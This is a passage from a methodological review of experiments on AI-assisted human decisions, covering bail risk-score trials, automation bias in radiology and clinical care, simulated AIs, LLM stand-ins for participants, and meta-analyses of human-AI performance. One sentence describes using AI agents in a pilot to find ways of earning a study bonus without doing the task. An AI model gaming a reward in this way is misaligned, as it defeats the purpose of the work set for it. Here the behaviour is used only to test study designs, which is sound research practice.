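If that estimate is right, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented little misconduct. The error count does not capture this, because it counts a defendant who would be rearrested with or without bail as a correct detention.

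### Considering both potential outcomes

The error count uses only Y(0), the outcome without cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also considers Y(1), the outcome with cash bail, and distinguishes four groups of defendants.

| Group | New arrest without cash bail? | New arrest with cash bail? | Correct decision if only Y(0) counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | No cash bail |
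| Preventable | Yes | No | Cash bail |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Cash bail |
| Backlash | No | Yes | No cash bail |

Their method lets a court place a high value on bail for the preventable group and none on bail for the hopeless group. Unlike the Dane County analysis, it requires exchangeability.

Imai and colleagues defend this assumption for a trial they ran in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from electronic files, without a hearing, so neither lawyers' arguments nor the defendant's presence could have influenced them. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's written account, which they analysed with the help of a language model.

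The Utah data, which cover 9,855 first arrests, also show how much the earlier method depends on leniency. Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, and seeing the PSA led them to release more people without cash bail. The table gives the percentages from Imai and colleagues' tables as numbers per 1,000 defendants.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 |
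| New arrest within two years | 22 | 30 |
| No new arrest | 161 | 206 |

Subtracting as before gives 8 more missed cases and 45 fewer needless interventions, so errors fell by nearly 40 per 1,000. The advice is a net benefit unless a missed case is more than about five times as bad as needless bail. But the rearrest rate among released defendants did not fall (it was about 12% without the PSA and 13% with it). Errors fell because judges released more people in a population where most were not rearrested. That is worthwhile by this measure, but it is not evidence that judges became better at identifying who would be rearrested.

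### When one case affects another

In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without advice. Seeing the advice in some cases may change how a judge handles the rest. The main Dane County commissioner told Greiner and colleagues that, as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing the scores he was not shown. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA also influenced the cases without a printout, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

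Defendants who were arrested again were a related problem because the commissioner might remember their earlier scores, so the accuracy analysis includes only first arrests. The Utah trial instead kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, although a judge could still learn from other people's scores.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider another possibility, that earlier advice changes how willing a judge is to follow later advice. Let J be the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that differs from the judge's own view. In each of their three models, J starts from a baseline b and depends on the judge's earlier cases:

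- **Treatment exposure:** J = b + a × (share of earlier cases that came with advice). A judge who sees the tool regularly makes it part of the routine, while one who sees it occasionally may ignore it to stay consistent.
- **Capacity constraint:** J = b − a × (share of earlier cases that came with a high-risk warning). The judge can respond to only so many warnings.
- **Low trust:** J = b − a × (share of earlier cases that came with advice that proved wrong). Visible mistakes make the judge less willing to follow the tool.

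The number a measures how strongly earlier cases matter. These formulas are the simplest versions, in which J changes in a straight line.

Suppose that always following the advice would raise the bail rate by 10 percentage points, and that b is 0.5 and a is 0.4. Suppose also that half of the recommendations are high-risk warnings and a quarter are wrong. The table shows the increase in the bail rate that a trial would measure if the judge saw advice in a random half of cases, and the increase if the judge saw it in every case.

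| Model | Advice in half of cases | Advice in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | 7 points | 9 points |
| Capacity constraint | 4 points | 3 points |
| Low trust | 4.5 points | 4 points |

A trial that gives advice in half of cases therefore underestimates the effect of full use under the first model and overestimates it under the other two. Researchers cannot correct the estimate without knowing which model, if any, describes the judge. The low-trust model fits bail decisions poorly, as Raji and Liu acknowledge, because a judge decides many more cases before learning how one turned out and never learns what a detained person would have done.

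N still cancels under all of these models. Earlier advice changes the judge's decisions, but not how a defendant would behave under a given decision, and random assignment still makes the two groups of defendants alike. The trial correctly measures the difference in errors while half of the cases have advice, but the difference could change once every case has it.

### Evidence of interference

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first analysis of the Dane County trial, tested for spillover between cases and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu argue that this test could not have detected the kind of spillover they describe. The test reshuffles which cases have advice but keeps the share with advice at one half. After the first few dozen cases, a judge's average exposure is close to one half in any order, so reshuffling hardly changes J. The test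 can detect whether advice in one case affects the next few, but not whether the judge would behave differently if every case had advice.

To see how much the design might matter, Raji and Liu invented additional judges and simulated their decisions with the Dane County data, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. They varied one feature of the trial at a time:

- **Share of cases with advice.** They compared two judges who each saw advice in half of their cases with one who always saw it and one who never did. They also compared three judges who each saw advice in a third of their cases with three who saw it in 60%, 30% and 10%. These changes altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The differences were greatest with one judge at 100% and the other at 0%.
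- **Threshold for a warning.** Lowering the score that counts as high-risk produced more warnings and a smaller measured effect on decisions. It made little difference to how often decisions matched the recorded outcomes.
- **Accuracy of the advice.** The actual recommendations matched the recorded outcomes in about 54% of cases. When the researchers corrected some of the wrong ones, simulated judges followed the advice more and its measured effect grew.

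The tenfold figure needs caution because non-white women made up only 8% of the defendants in the published analysis, and a change can look large as a multiple when the original effect is small. A more basic limitation is that the researchers programmed the simulated judges to follow the advice according to the three models. The results therefore show how much interference could distort a trial if judges behave this way, but are not evidence that they do.

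Interference can also arise from limited capacity, even if the decision-maker's thinking does not change. Suppose the hospital randomly selects 500 of 1,000 patients to have their risk scores shown to nurses, and both groups compete for the follow-up programme's 100 places. If seeing the scores makes nurses more alert to risk, they might enrol 60 patients with scores shown and 40 without. Showing the score would appear to raise enrolment from 8% to 12%, but showing it for every patient could not add any places. Reserving 50 places for each group would prevent this interference.

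### Randomising the decision-makers

To measure the effect of full use, Raji and Liu recommend randomising at two levels. Researchers first randomly assign each judge a share of cases that will come with advice, then randomly choose which cases those are. In the simplest version, some judges always see the advice and others never do. Judges who never see it also can't learn to guess the scores.

Intermediate shares provide more information. Suppose some judges see advice in 20% of their cases and others in 80%. If the effect of advice within each judge's caseload is the same at both levels, there is little sign that exposure matters. If the effect is larger at 80%, the treatment-exposure model becomes more plausible, and researchers can estimate how the effect might change as the share approaches 100%.

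This design needs many more decision-makers. Raji and Liu's worked example has two identical judges, but real judges differ in how often they set bail. If only two take part and the one with advice sets less bail, the advice or the judge's own leniency could explain the difference equally well. The number of judges therefore limits what the trial can show, even if each decides thousands of cases. Researchers must also send similar defendants to each group of judges; otherwise N will differ between the groups and no longer cancel.

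Dane County could not have used this design because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases. Randomising by case was reasonable there, and it gave an estimate for a court in which half of the cases had advice. When the trial ended, the county began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, a level of use that the trial had not tested.

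## Substitute tasks, participants and AI systems

In Dane County, the commissioner who normally set bail did so in real cases, using the tool that the county later adopted. Most experiments replace at least one part of this setup. Researchers may give people a different task, recruit people who do not do the job, invent the AI's answers, or move the work into a laboratory. Any of these changes can affect how people use advice, even if the study has a good outcome measure and a clear scoring rule.

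### Predicting the AI's answer instead of deciding

Researchers often test an explanation by asking participants to predict what the AI will decide, assuming that anyone who can do so understands it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this a proxy task and tests whether it leads to the same conclusions as having participants make the decision that the AI is meant to support.

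Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. In the prediction experiment, 183 participants learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its answers alone, and 65 saw its answers with explanations.

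The explanations came in two styles. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had identified, which were sometimes wrong. For example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Everyone who was given explanations saw 12 meals with each style.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
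|---|---|---|
| Preferred example-based explanations | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred rule-based explanations | 38% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong, with rules | 41% | 48% |

(In the prediction experiment, a correct answer is one that matches the AI's.)

Both preference and trust reversed: 58% of people trusted the example-based AI more when predicting its answers, but 65% trusted the rule-based AI more when making the decision. The results of the prediction experiment also didn't indicate that examples would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Neither did people's preferences in the decision experiment, where they favoured the rule-based style even though it left them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

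Overall, participants in the decision experiment were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with explanations. The two styles did not differ significantly on this measure.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the advice. The researchers also had 11 people think aloud during the decision task, and 8 preferred the examples, as in the prediction experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely, but 11 people are too few to show this.

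The two online experiments differed in more than the task. Participants earned $2 in one and $5 in the other, and only those predicting the AI's answer knew the true fat content. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out these other differences.

For the follow-up programme, the equivalent task would be to guess a patient's risk score from its explanation. A nurse could become very good at this without getting better at choosing patients.

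### Novices in place of professionals

Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Half of the 22 papers acknowledge the limits of recruiting lay people, and in about 45% the task did not match the participants' expertise. However, novices are sometimes the intended users. Crowd workers were reasonable participants in the experiment with an AI that estimates the fat in a meal, because such an AI would mostly serve the general public.

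Expertise can change the effect of advice considerably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

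Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. They rated the harmless spot as certainly not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Three very experienced specialists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The AI also helped the trainees more, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, while the specialists already found 94% without it. An experiment that used trainees in place of specialists would have overstated both the harm and the benefit of the AI for specialists. With three readers in each group, the size of these differences is uncertain.

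Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a similar pattern among 259 hospital clinicians. Seeing mostly wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions by 10 percentage points for physicians and 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. The researchers did not test this exploratory comparison for statistical significance.

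### Simulated AI systems

Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI will be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, placed the AI's errors at the same six points in the sequence for every participant. But the researchers' choice of error rate can determine which design looks better.

In the meal decisions, participants were right 78% of the time with examples and 81% with rules when the AI was correct, and 63% and 48% when it was wrong. If the AI is correct a share a of the time, the advantage of examples is

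0.15(1 − a) − 0.03a = 0.15 − 0.18a

When the AI is correct 75% of the time, as in the experiment, examples are 1.5 points ahead. At 95%, rules would be about 2 points ahead if people responded to correct and incorrect advice as they did in the experiment. This calculation shows that an overall score from a simulated AI applies only to the error rate that the researchers chose. It does not show that rules would be better at 95%, because the 3-point difference on correct advice could be due to chance.

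Sometimes researchers simulate the person's response as well. Some AI systems hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and tell the user to decide alone. To evaluate such a system, researchers often combine AI predictions with decisions that people made without AI. This approach assumes that people will decide the same way when they know a prediction is hidden. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with written cases based on 45 patients who had trouble breathing. Clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these.

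The table covers only the predictions that the system would hide, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The usual simulation would have assumed that the last column matched the first. Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the change.

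This experiment also involved a substitution, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the correct diagnoses, which a hospital would not have. A real system would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

### The laboratory and the clinic

Professionals may also behave differently when no patient is waiting for the result. Researchers can test this in breast screening, because radiologists can read the same images with and without a patient waiting.

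For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists' original decisions about which women to call back for more tests were significantly better on average than their laboratory decisions, and varied less between radiologists.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary work. About 1% of all the mammograms read there showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised false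 alarms for 27% of the healthy women, compared with 20% in the clinic, though this difference was not significant. Evans and colleagues attribute the change in missed cancers to the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening, since people tend to miss rare targets more often. But the setting changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

Differences in information may explain some of the disagreement. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that in two earlier studies where radiologists detected more in the clinic than in the test, they had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images in the clinic that the test left out. In their own study, ten expert readers each reread about 200 of their past cases. Agreement between the new readings and the original reports, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.72 in the reader's usual clinic.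 It was 0.69 in the laboratory when readers did not have the woman's earlier mammograms. Another group read one set of images twice under identical laboratory conditions, and each reader's two readings agreed at only 0.77.

Soh and colleagues also saw signs that readers detected more cancers in the tests than in the clinic. This is hard to interpret because the researchers had tried to give each reader ten cancers they had originally found and ten they had missed. A reader who had missed a cancer through a momentary lapse would tend to do better on a second reading, whether in a test or in the clinic.

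Where radiologists take a test may matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of standard test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant overall difference in performance, though different radiologists did the readings in each place. Both groups knew they were taking a test, and knowing that no patient is affected could matter more. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists with no limit on call-backs called back between 18.5% and 34% of the women, compared with the usual 10% at a first screening in Australia. But they also lacked the women's histories and earlier images, and may have expected a test to contain more cancers than usual.

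A laboratory test can still help identify the better radiologists. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) matched the test scores of 447 British readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who detected many cancers in practice had significantly higher test scores than those who detected few and called back many healthy women.

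If people perform better or worse in the laboratory than in practice, the difference matters less when a study compares laboratory decisions with and without advice. But the value of the advice can also depend on the setting. Suppose an AI flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. In a laboratory study where half of the women have cancer, 90% of its flags are right, but in a clinic where 1% do, only about 8% are. A radiologist who correctly learned to trust the flags in the laboratory would be wrong to trust them as much in the clinic.

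An experiment may also remove reasons that staff have at work for following or avoiding AI advice. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk. In German breast screening, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI's own viewer to read the cases it had marked as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because that software made it easier to discuss cases with colleagues. An experiment that displays advice on every case would not reveal this habit.

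### Conversational and changing systems

A risk score is the same for every nurse who opens the same record, but a chat assistant's advice also depends on what the nurse types. One nurse might paste in the discharge summary and ask about the main risks. Another might mention that the patient lives alone, or ask why it is safe to send him home. In the causal diagram, this adds arrows from Z and D_H to D_A, because the nurse's bedside knowledge and opinion now affect the advice. Which information belongs to X and which to Z can then differ between nurses, even with the same patient and model.

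Testing a chat assistant alone is a poor substitute for testing it in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers would also need to examine the conversations to find out whether the physicians asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

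*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers about human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. Many of these studies concern security risks such as biological weapons, but the problems they raise also affect chat assistants that support decisions.

People differ in their skill with AI, and that skill changes over time. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from an assistant, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure skill in advance and balance it between the groups, or train everyone before the study. Training makes sense only if the hospital would also train its nurses.

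The assistant can also change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a publicly available model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. If an update reaches everyone at once, random assignment still gives a fair comparison, but the result is an average across versions. Suppose an assistant improves nurses' decisions by 10 percentage points for two months, and an update then reduces the benefit to 2 points for the third. With equal numbers of decisions each month, the trial's estimate would be 7.3 points, but a hospital that adopted the assistant afterwards would get a benefit of 2 points. If nurses had different versions at the same time, the researchers would also need to know which version each nurse had.

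The comparison group needs the same care, because its members may have a similar chatbot on their phones. If 30% of the nurses in that group used one and gained the full benefit of 10 points, the measured benefit would be only 7 points. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI.

A chat assistant's name does not fully specify the system under test. Researchers should record the exact version, any standing instructions that the provider or hospital has added, the safety filters, and the tools available to the model, such as web search. They also need to report how much practice the users had and what the comparison group could use. According to Paskov and colleagues, providers could help by guaranteeing a fixed version for the whole study, but researchers cannot arrange this alone.

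### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting new people for every version of a system is expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models as participants. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this approach against an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. Its 50 participants saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, which sounded confident, moderately sure or doubtful. They chose whether to rely on the completed answer or look up the answer themselves. The published results give 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of confidence.

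Wang and Hu gave the same questions to several open models and measured the probability that each would choose to rely on the answer. The closest model, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. When the wording was confident, people relied on 90% of the mathematics answers and 83% of the law answers, compared with rates of 43% and 33% for Mistral Small.

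These errors might not matter to a researcher who only wants to know how reliance differs between subjects. Wang and Hu therefore also compared the differences between every pair of subjects.

| Source of the estimate | Average error in the difference between two subjects |
|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, the largest model tested | 19.6 points |
| Mistral Small | 8.3 points |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | 4.6 points |
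| A second human study of the same size (simulated) | 3.5 points |

Assuming no difference was more accurate than using either model. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 rates in roughly the right order, but much of that order reflects people's greater reliance on confident answers. Giving models varied descriptions of the person to imitate did not solve the problem. For one smaller model, it reduced the average error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

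The test covers one task, and the figure for a second human study assumes that a person's decisions are independent of each other. Wang and Hu did not test the leading commercial models, which might do better. Anyone who wants to use one of them in place of participants would first need to check it against human results for a similar task.

Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested can neither replace human measurements nor reliably show which conditions are worth testing on people. Language models may still be useful in a pilot. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed using AI agents to try out a study before recruiting anyone. If an agent finds a way to earn the bonus without doing the task, the researchers can fix the flaw even if people would not have found it. Calculating the rational benchmark is also safe, because the benchmark does not predict how people will behave.

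### When a substitution is defensible

A substitution is easiest to defend when it does not change anything the conclusion depends on. For example, predicting the AI's behaviour is a suitable task for someone whose real job is to anticipate it, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car. A simulated AI can be used to test whether people notice a particular kind of mistake, as long as the researchers do not present the overall accuracy as a forecast for a real system.

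Knowing the direction of the error can also be enough. If there is good evidence that specialists resist false findings better than trainees, negligible harm among trainees suggests negligible harm among specialists. A large benefit among trainees does not suggest a large benefit among specialists, because specialists may have less room to improve.

Sometimes a realistic study would be unethical. Jabbour and colleagues could not have deliberately given clinicians wrong predictions about real patients. This is a good reason to use written cases, but the resulting percentages may still not be accurate for a ward.

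Researchers can test the substitution directly if they can run a small version of the study with the real participants. Suppose a risk score improves nursing students' choices by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3, and improves a small group of discharge nurses' choices by 5 points, with a margin of 9. The difference is 3 points, and its margin of error is √(3² + 9²), or about 9.5. The difference is not statistically significant, but the nurses' gain could be anywhere from 12 points smaller than the students' to 6 points larger. To show that students are a fair substitute, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could accept, then recruit enough nurses to rule out a larger one.

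## External validity: from the study to the deployed system

A trial with real discharge nurses still covers only those nurses, one version of the risk score and one hospital. Another hospital considering the score will want to know whether it can expect the same benefit. External validity is how far a finding holds for people, systems, outcomes and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides external validity into much the same four parts, which it takes from an older framework for experiments.

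Two hospitals may differ in the people, system, outcome and setting of the follow-up programme. The people are the nurses and their patients. The system is the model, its version and how the screen presents the score. The outcome might be readmission to one hospital or deterioration anywhere. The setting includes the time a nurse has for each patient and the number of places in the programme.

### When an effect carries over

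A difference between the study and the deployment matters only if it involves an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size of the effect. For a result to carry over, effect modifiers must have similar distributions in both settings, or researchers must measure them and adjust for the differences.

Suppose a risk score raises the share of places that go to the right patients by 10 percentage points among nurses with less than two years' experience, and by 2 points among the rest. If 80% of the nurses in the study are new, the average gain is 8.4 points. At a hospital where 25% are new, the expected gain is

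0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points

This adjustment works only if the researchers recorded experience, the study included both kinds of nurse, and no other modifier differs between the hospitals. If every nurse in the study was new, researchers cannot use its data to estimate the effect on experienced nurses. An online experiment has the same problem with bedside information (Z). If no participant had any, weighting the participants differently cannot account for it.

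The effect predicted for a new site can also depend on how researchers express the study's result. If advice reduces the error rate from 40% to 30%, it removes 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the errors. At a hospital where nurses make errors in 20% of cases without advice, subtracting 10 points gives a predicted error rate of 10%, while removing a quarter of the errors gives 15%. The study alone does not show whether the absolute or the relative reduction will hold elsewhere.

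### Matching a study to a deployment

Guerdan and colleagues propose a simpler check that needs no estimates of effects:

1. Decide whether the outcome in the deployment is decision-dependent or decision-independent.
2. Ask people who know the field which problems are likely there, such as measurement error or the effects of past decisions.
3. See whether the study used a similar prediction task, including the same type of outcome.

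They illustrate it with the jellybean experiment on delayed advice and a model that helps a school allocate tutoring. The table gives the details of the comparison.

| | Counting jellybeans | Allocating tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Can the decision change the outcome? | No | Yes, tutoring can turn a fail into a pass |
| Does the record match the target? | Yes, the count is exact | Only partly, because an exam mark can miss what a pupil has learned |
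| Does the person know things the model does not? | Hardly | Yes, a teacher may know that a pupil has been ill |
| Did past decisions shape the data? | No | Yes, last year's tutoring raised some marks |

The two tasks differ in every row, so the procedure gives little reason to expect the jellybean result in a school. Guerdan and colleagues think it is most likely to carry over to tasks where these problems are small. Yet *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives parole as an example of a decision that a slower algorithm might improve, and parole is far more like tutoring than like the jellybean task.

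The result may transfer despite a poor match. The differences in the table make it hard for the school to tell whether teachers chose the right pupils, but they matter less for whether teachers think harder while they wait. That may depend more on how rushed the teachers are, which the procedure does not cover.

The effect of a delay may also depend on what people take it to mean. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, while the pattern reversed for human predictions. This need not contradict the jellybean result, since lower trust helps people who have a poor algorithm and harms people who have a good one. Before applying either finding, a school would need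 to know how accurate its own model is, which it could not infer from the type of outcome.

### Does matching predict transfer?

Guerdan and colleagues say only where a finding "may be most likely to generalize". They do not test the procedure, and there seems to be no published test. Testing it would require trying the same interventions on tasks of both types and checking whether results agree more often within a type than across types.

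Some experiments show that a shared type is not enough. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 crowd workers two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out.

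The researchers measured appropriate reliance as

rate of following advice that would help ÷ rate of following advice that would not

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer significantly raised the ratio on the logic questions, but no intervention did so on the jars. Both tasks have exact answers that no decision can change, and the same people did both, so the matching procedure would treat them as close equivalents. However, Bo and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, and separate analyses give weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test would. Each task had only two questions.

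In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues held even more constant across three tasks, using the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares the accuracy on two of those tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
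| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's benefit to people carried over, with gains of 14 and 9 points, but complementarity did not, because only the bird-watchers beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people's ability relative to the AI modifies the effect, and the procedure leaves it out. Lai and colleagues similarly warn that people may rely on AI more when a task is hard for them, so results may not hold where people outperform the model.

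A shared type is not necessary either, since Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion with both types of outcome.

Deployed systems of the same type also differ. Liu and colleagues describe two systems that aim to help students at risk, both with decision-dependent outcomes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of an early-warning system in Wisconsin's schools found little or no effect. The students, the help they received and the study methods all differed, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to one cause.

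A mismatch therefore identifies a claim that needs more evidence, but a match gives only limited reason for confidence because it leaves most effect modifiers unexamined.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) are more sceptical in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of their paper on underspecified experiments. They argue that we can learn from experiments only about behaviour in the artificial worlds researchers create, and that extrapolating from them "will always be a leap of faith". They are mainly concerned that participants do not bring their ordinary goals into an experiment, and choosing a task with the right type of outcome would not change that.

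Data from inside an experiment cannot establish what will happen outside it, but some extrapolations are better supported than others. The prediction of a 4-point gain at the second hospital rests on stated assumptions, and a pilot there could show that it is wrong. Hullman and colleagues recommend fully specifying the decision problem for other reasons, but doing so also helps with extrapolation. Researchers who do not know what problem the participants thought they were solving cannot say which effect they hope will hold elsewhere.

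### What a pooled average can say

Combining many experiments may reduce the influence of any one experiment's peculiarities. For their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

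| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. A hospital whose rules require a nurse to decide will care mainly about the comparison with people alone (first row). The comparison with the better of the two (second row) matters if the hospital could let the model decide.

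The negative average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A mixture of 30% of the first case and 70% of the second would produce roughly the observed average of −0.23. Reversing those proportions would give about +0.16, with no change in the people or the AI. The overall figure therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose, just as the average gain in the nurse example depended on how many nurses were new.

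Results also varied widely between experiments. If the experiments were weighted about equally in the average, the width of the confidence interval implies that their results had a standard deviation of around 0.8. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation. The result of another experiment could therefore easily fall anywhere between −1.8 and +1.3. The interval in the table covers only the uncertainty about the average.

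Pooling studies reduces random error but does not correct for an omission they all share. If 100 experiments each have a margin of error of 0.4, their average has a margin of 0.04. But if bedside information would raise the benefit by 0.3 and no experiment provided any, the average will be 0.3 too low, and adding experiments of the same kind will shrink the margin without correcting that error.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 106 experiments covered Z, Y* or the effects of decisions. The experiments overlap in period and subject with the 72 studies that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, most of which covered none of these, so they probably have a similar gap. Vaccaro and colleagues report that about 85% of the results come from tasks with a fixed set of options, and that many experiments used a single measure of accuracy. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final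 decision after receiving the AI's input.

Vaccaro and colleagues may have narrowed their sample further with their inclusion rule. Each paper had to report how well people, the AI and the combination performed, which is easiest when every case has a known right answer. The Dane County trial, for example, could produce only a range for the algorithm's performance on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and participants in their sample may not represent practical use.

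Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study also had one session, no practice and 30 cases, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 papers included a condition with such feedback. The average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

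The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the average was −0.31, and with both it was +0.30, based on only 24 results. None of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Real work may not resemble either condition. A nurse who uses a score for a year has time to learn, but may never hear what happened to patients who went to another hospital.

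In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Almost all of these studies are new, so the repeated pattern is good evidence that it is not limited to older models.

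The second comparison, however, uses only 171 of the results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents also excluded simple predictive models, so the update does not cover a risk score like the one in the follow-up programme. In the update, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did, which suggests that the choice of participants matters. But this is a correlation across studies, and crowd workers may also have had different tasks.

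Together, these averages are a good reason not to assume that a person working with an AI will outperform the better of the two working alone. They do not predict the result at a particular hospital, which would depend on whether the nurses or the AI perform better alone, what the nurses know, and what they have time to learn.

### A written specification

Lai and colleagues note that papers often neither justify their choice of task nor say how far the results should generalise. Researchers could do both in a one-page specification written before the study begins. It would state the estimand, the cases, what the person and the model each know, the decision, the proxy and target outcomes, and the comparison. It would then list the causal links the study leaves out and, for each, the claim the study therefore cannot support.

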